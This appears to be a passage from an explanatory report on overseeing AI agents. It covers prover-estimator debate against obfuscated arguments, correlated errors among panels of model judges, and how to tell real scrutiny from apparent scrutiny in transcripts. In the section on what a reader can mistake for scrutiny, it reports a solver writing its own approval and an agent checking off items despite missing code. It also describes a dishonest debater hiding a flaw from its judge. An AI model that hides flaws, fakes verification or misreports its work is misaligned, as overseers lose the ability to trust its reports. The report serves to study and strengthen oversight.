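An honest critic can lose a debate even when the judge follows every step. In the example about counting primes, the opponent has to know which half of the count is wrong. A dishonest agent can divide its argument so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had appeared in debates between people.

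*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest agent claims that the number is prime. A quick test shows that this is false, but finding the factors could take any computer impractically long. The agent divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, it attacks a true claim and loses.

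In prover–estimator debate, one agent, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The size of the estimate's error determines how much the prover gains if it chose the right direction, or loses if it chose the wrong one.

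Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

expected gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

In this simplified, one-round version, the prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The estimator can't win by doubting everything either. If it gives a 50% chance to a claim the prover can show is true, the prover picks that claim and gains 0.5. The full protocol repeats the process on smaller and smaller claims, and a human judges the last one.

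The method can reject sound arguments that depend on too many uncertain steps. If an argument needs 20 independent steps to be right and the estimator gives each a 95% chance, the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being right. Even if every step is true, the prover can gain at most 0.05 by challenging any one of them. By contrast, an argument that most studies support a drug still holds if a few of the studies are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Their protocol guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable and it can answer each of the smaller claims.

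The support so far is mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of their main theorem in July 2026. In the proof, each extra claim per round also multiplies the computation allowed to the estimator by about eight, so a prover could offer only a few claims at a time. No experiment has yet shown that models can learn to give suitable estimates.

### Panels of reviewers and what their agreement is worth

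Instead of setting up a debate, a developer may ask several models to review the same work, then approve it if they agree. No model on the panel gains by finding a flaw, so the politeness and conformity that debate discourages can return.

Carro and colleagues tested this by having groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had just read. They instructed each copy to start with a true or false belief about the topic. When the copies had to reach a consensus, 54% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Following the majority can't fully explain this drop, because accuracy also fell from 93% to 82% in groups that began with a correct majority. The requirement to agree sometimes led the other copies to adopt one mistaken copy's answer.

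Discussion among copies of the same model left accuracy about the same when they didn't have to reach a consensus. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, though these judges also had different personas. In the human groups, accuracy was 63% after reading the debate and 62% after talking about it. *SLMJury* (2026) found that no group of small models judged answers better after discussion than its strongest member did alone.

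Even without any discussion, agreement may be weak evidence. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, whether the work is sound or flawed, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. One approval makes the odds 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, that the work is sound. If all three approve independently, the odds multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or 64 to 1

If the second and third agents copy the first one's approval, they add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, compared with 98.5% if all three had judged independently.

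Real reviewers fall between these cases. In a simple model, they all give the same verdict for a shared reason in a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then *c*, and the odds after three approvals are:

odds = (*c* × 0.8 + (1 − *c*) × 0.8³) / (*c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × 0.2³)

| Correlation between errors | Odds after three approvals |
|---|---|
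| 0 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 |

A correlation of just 0.2 removes most of the extra evidence, because a mistake shared by all three is much more common than three separate mistakes at once.

Measured correlations are at least this high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses on questions with known answers. They used ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

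Better models don't solve the problem. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. In the simple model, three independent approvals at 92% accuracy would give odds of about 1,500 to 1. The 0.56 correlation cuts the odds to 19 to 1, not much better than the 11.5 to 1 from a single approval.

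Using models from different companies may not help much. The frontier judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as among three Gemini models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, so the benefit probably depends on which models a developer combines. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

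A developer can look for shared errors by rephrasing or reversing a question and checking whether the reviewers' answers contradict each other. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses a shared mistake when the reviewers' wrong answers are consistent with each other. The only direct way to measure shared errors is to give the reviewers cases whose answers someone has established by other means.

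### What a reader can mistake for scrutiny

Someone reading the transcript has to judge how much the agents checked. Suppose three agents review a change to a program that issues refunds. They adopt a five-stage process, mark 14 functions as "reviewed" and approve unanimously. In another review, one agent reports that an order of $0 produces a refund of $10. The agent that wrote the change runs that case, gets $10 and corrects the code, and the reviewer reruns the case before approving. The second transcript may be much shorter, but it includes a test that the program failed and the resulting fix.

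| In the transcript | Why it may mean little | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A long procedure | Agents can refine steps without carrying them out | A step whose result changed the verdict, or could have |
| Recorded checks | Writing "verified" takes no checking | Inputs and results that someone else can reproduce |
| Unanimous approval | Reviewers may copy each other or share an error | Verdicts stored before the discussion |
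| Many objections | A critic may gain by objecting | A specific fault, and evidence that settles it |

Earlier sections give examples of the first three, including the CooperBench agent that checked off every item although promised code was missing. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic even wrote its own approval, stating in one solution that "the judge is convinced". Meanwhile, the real judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's steps.

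A changed answer is a better sign if the agent names the fact or argument that changed it. It isn't proof, since Hao and colleagues found that a plausible but false argument could move GPT-4o from a right answer to a wrong one. The reader has to check whether the stated reason is true and whether it was new to the discussion. An objection is still unresolved if the agent that raised it simply gave way, even if every agent approves afterwards.

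The kind of evidence people rely on also seems to matter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Careful readers may have noticed more of the physical evidence, so telling everyone to look for it might help less than this gap suggests. But asking a judge to name the evidence behind a verdict and check one piece of it takes little effort.

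Before relying on a review process, a developer can plant known errors in sound work and count how many the reviewers find, and how often they object to work without errors. Missed errors reveal polite approval and shared blind spots, while false objections reveal empty contrarianism. Neither measure depends on how thorough the transcript looks, though planted errors may be easier to find than those a capable model makes on its own.
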